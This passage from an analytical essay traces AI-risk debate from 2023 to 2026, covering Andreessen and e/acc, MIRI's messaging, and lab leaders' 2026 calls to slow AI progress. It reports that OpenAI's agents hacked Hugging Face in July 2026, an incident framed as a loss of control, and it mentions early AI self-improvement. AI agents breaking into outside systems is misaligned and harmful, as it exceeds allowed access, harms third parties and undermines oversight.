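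Andreessen was reacting to more than Yudkowsky. He told an interviewer that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). By then Hinton had left Google and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement, which surely alarmed more officials than a joke at a press briefing. Andreessen would probably have written something similar without the TIME article, but he would have lacked his most damaging example.

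News outlets repeated the label, for instance in the headline of Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. In October 2023 Andreessen published a second manifesto, in which he imagined 50 billion people settling other planets, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023). Many who shared his outlook called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". The e/acc movement had already started online in 2022, and the publicity of 2023 gave it a better-known opponent.

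### How others kept their distance

Opponents had a reason to treat all safety researchers as one group, so we can't tell from their writing how many ordinary people did the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recalls that after 2023 people who warned of existential risk gradually came to be disparaged as "AI doomers", whatever their estimates. Schumer, however, asked each person in a room for their own estimate, which makes sense only if he expected the answers to differ. Pollsters have asked many questions about AI but few about the people who study its risks. There is therefore good evidence that hostile commentators attributed Yudkowsky's certainty to his colleagues, but only weak evidence that other people did.

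Inside the field, the disagreement was partly about publicity. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the movement, described the two camps in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The moderates think a cautious message keeps them on good terms with academia, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful wording and might act if someone stated the case plainly. Alexander thought both sides were honest about their beliefs, but noticed that each happened to think its own beliefs made better publicity. That should make both a little suspicious of their own advice. Both could be right only if different messages work on different audiences.

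Others challenged Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster. In a LessWrong discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program by hand, had mocked neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. The thread also contained a version of Yudkowsky's reply to Patel, that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 even though they can't predict the weather two months ahead. But climate scientists can test their models against a long record of measured temperatures, and forecasters of superintelligence have no comparable record.

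Yudkowsky's older writing also affected MIRI's reputation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used his 2022 "dignity" post to accuse the institute of misrepresenting itself, and later apologized for being nasty. The commenter pointed out that more readers had agreed with the accusation than disagreed. Another reader replied that the people they talked to usually considered MIRI candid, whether or not those people liked the institute. A third had heard Bourgon on a Politico podcast, found him grounded and reasonable, and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky toward the same style.

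### From laughter to "pace the frontier"

In March 2023, a roomful of reporters laughed at a question about everyone on Earth dying. Three and a half years later, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for their own industry to slow down. Reporters and executives are different groups, so the contrast overstates how much either changed its mind. Most of the executives had signed the extinction statement in May 2023 but did not ask for a slowdown then. Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the pause letter.

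Several calls to slow AI development came close together in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of the month, employees of the leading AI laboratories had published a letter asking the government to prepare for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote on 6 September that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd once one understood the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, far below Yudkowsky's estimate.

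On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow advances in AI capabilities whenever safeguards couldn't keep up. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei.

None of them asked for what Yudkowsky had demanded. A Future of Life Institute statement came closest in October 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. It collected 100,000 signatures in about a month, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

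| Date | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signers of the pause letter | At least six months without training systems beyond GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by force |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it is safe |
| July 2026 | AI company employees | Preparations that would let governments slow development later |
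| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower gains in ability and outside evaluators, while training continues |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the employees for saying "pacing" instead of the earlier terms "pause," "slowdown" and "shutdown." He thought more people could sign because the employees left the full extent of the danger unstated. More than a thousand AI company employees had joined the calls by the autumn, so the moderate wording evidently suited them. The wording may also reflect harm done in 2023, if the pause letter and the TIME article had made the older terms hard for insiders to use. But the signers may simply have wanted something milder.

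### Why 2026?

Amodei said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He called the situation in 2026 "totally different", and pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and early signs of AI improving itself. The timing supports his explanation, although an executive would naturally rather say that new evidence changed his mind than that his critics had been right. Yudkowsky's arguments had been public for more than three years, and the calls to slow down came within about two months of the break-in.

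The two men agreed on more in 2023 than this suggests, since Yudkowsky also told the Bankless hosts that ChatGPT wasn't dangerous. They differed over whether it was safe to wait for warning signs. Yudkowsky expected no usable warning before catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 were plainly a warning, and OpenAI responded by pausing some training for a little over two weeks. That counts somewhat against his forecast, but it is less reassuring because the pauses were too short to solve anything.

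Competition explains why the calls came together. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so its leaders have a reason to stay quiet until others will join them. Axios and Fortune described laboratories that wanted governments or some outside body to restrain all of them at once. Once one prominent executive had spoken, it was much less risky for the next to agree, and Altman did so the same day.

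Self-interest is another explanation. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, includes a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public among the possibilities. Alberto also noted that two American companies led the field and that China seemed far behind, so the leaders had less to lose from a slowdown. Self-interest could explain why executives found the idea acceptable, but it explains Coxon's resignation poorly and doesn't account for a thousand employees with different employers and prospects.

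Years of warnings may still have prepared people to see the break-in as a loss of control rather than an ordinary security failure. Yudkowsky's interviews and book could have contributed, and so could Hinton, Bengio and the laboratories' own safety teams. This is a reasonable guess, but Amodei gave a different explanation. MIRI had the most to gain from claiming credit, but when it declared that autumn that the global conversation on AI had begun, it said this followed Coxon's resignation, the calls from executives and employees, and the incidents. The evidence that the 2023 appearances caused the change is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they changed MIRI.

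Governments were slower to act than the companies. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how well its successive models predicted text and had suggested using those figures to track the pace of progress. OpenAI had also released two new models by then.
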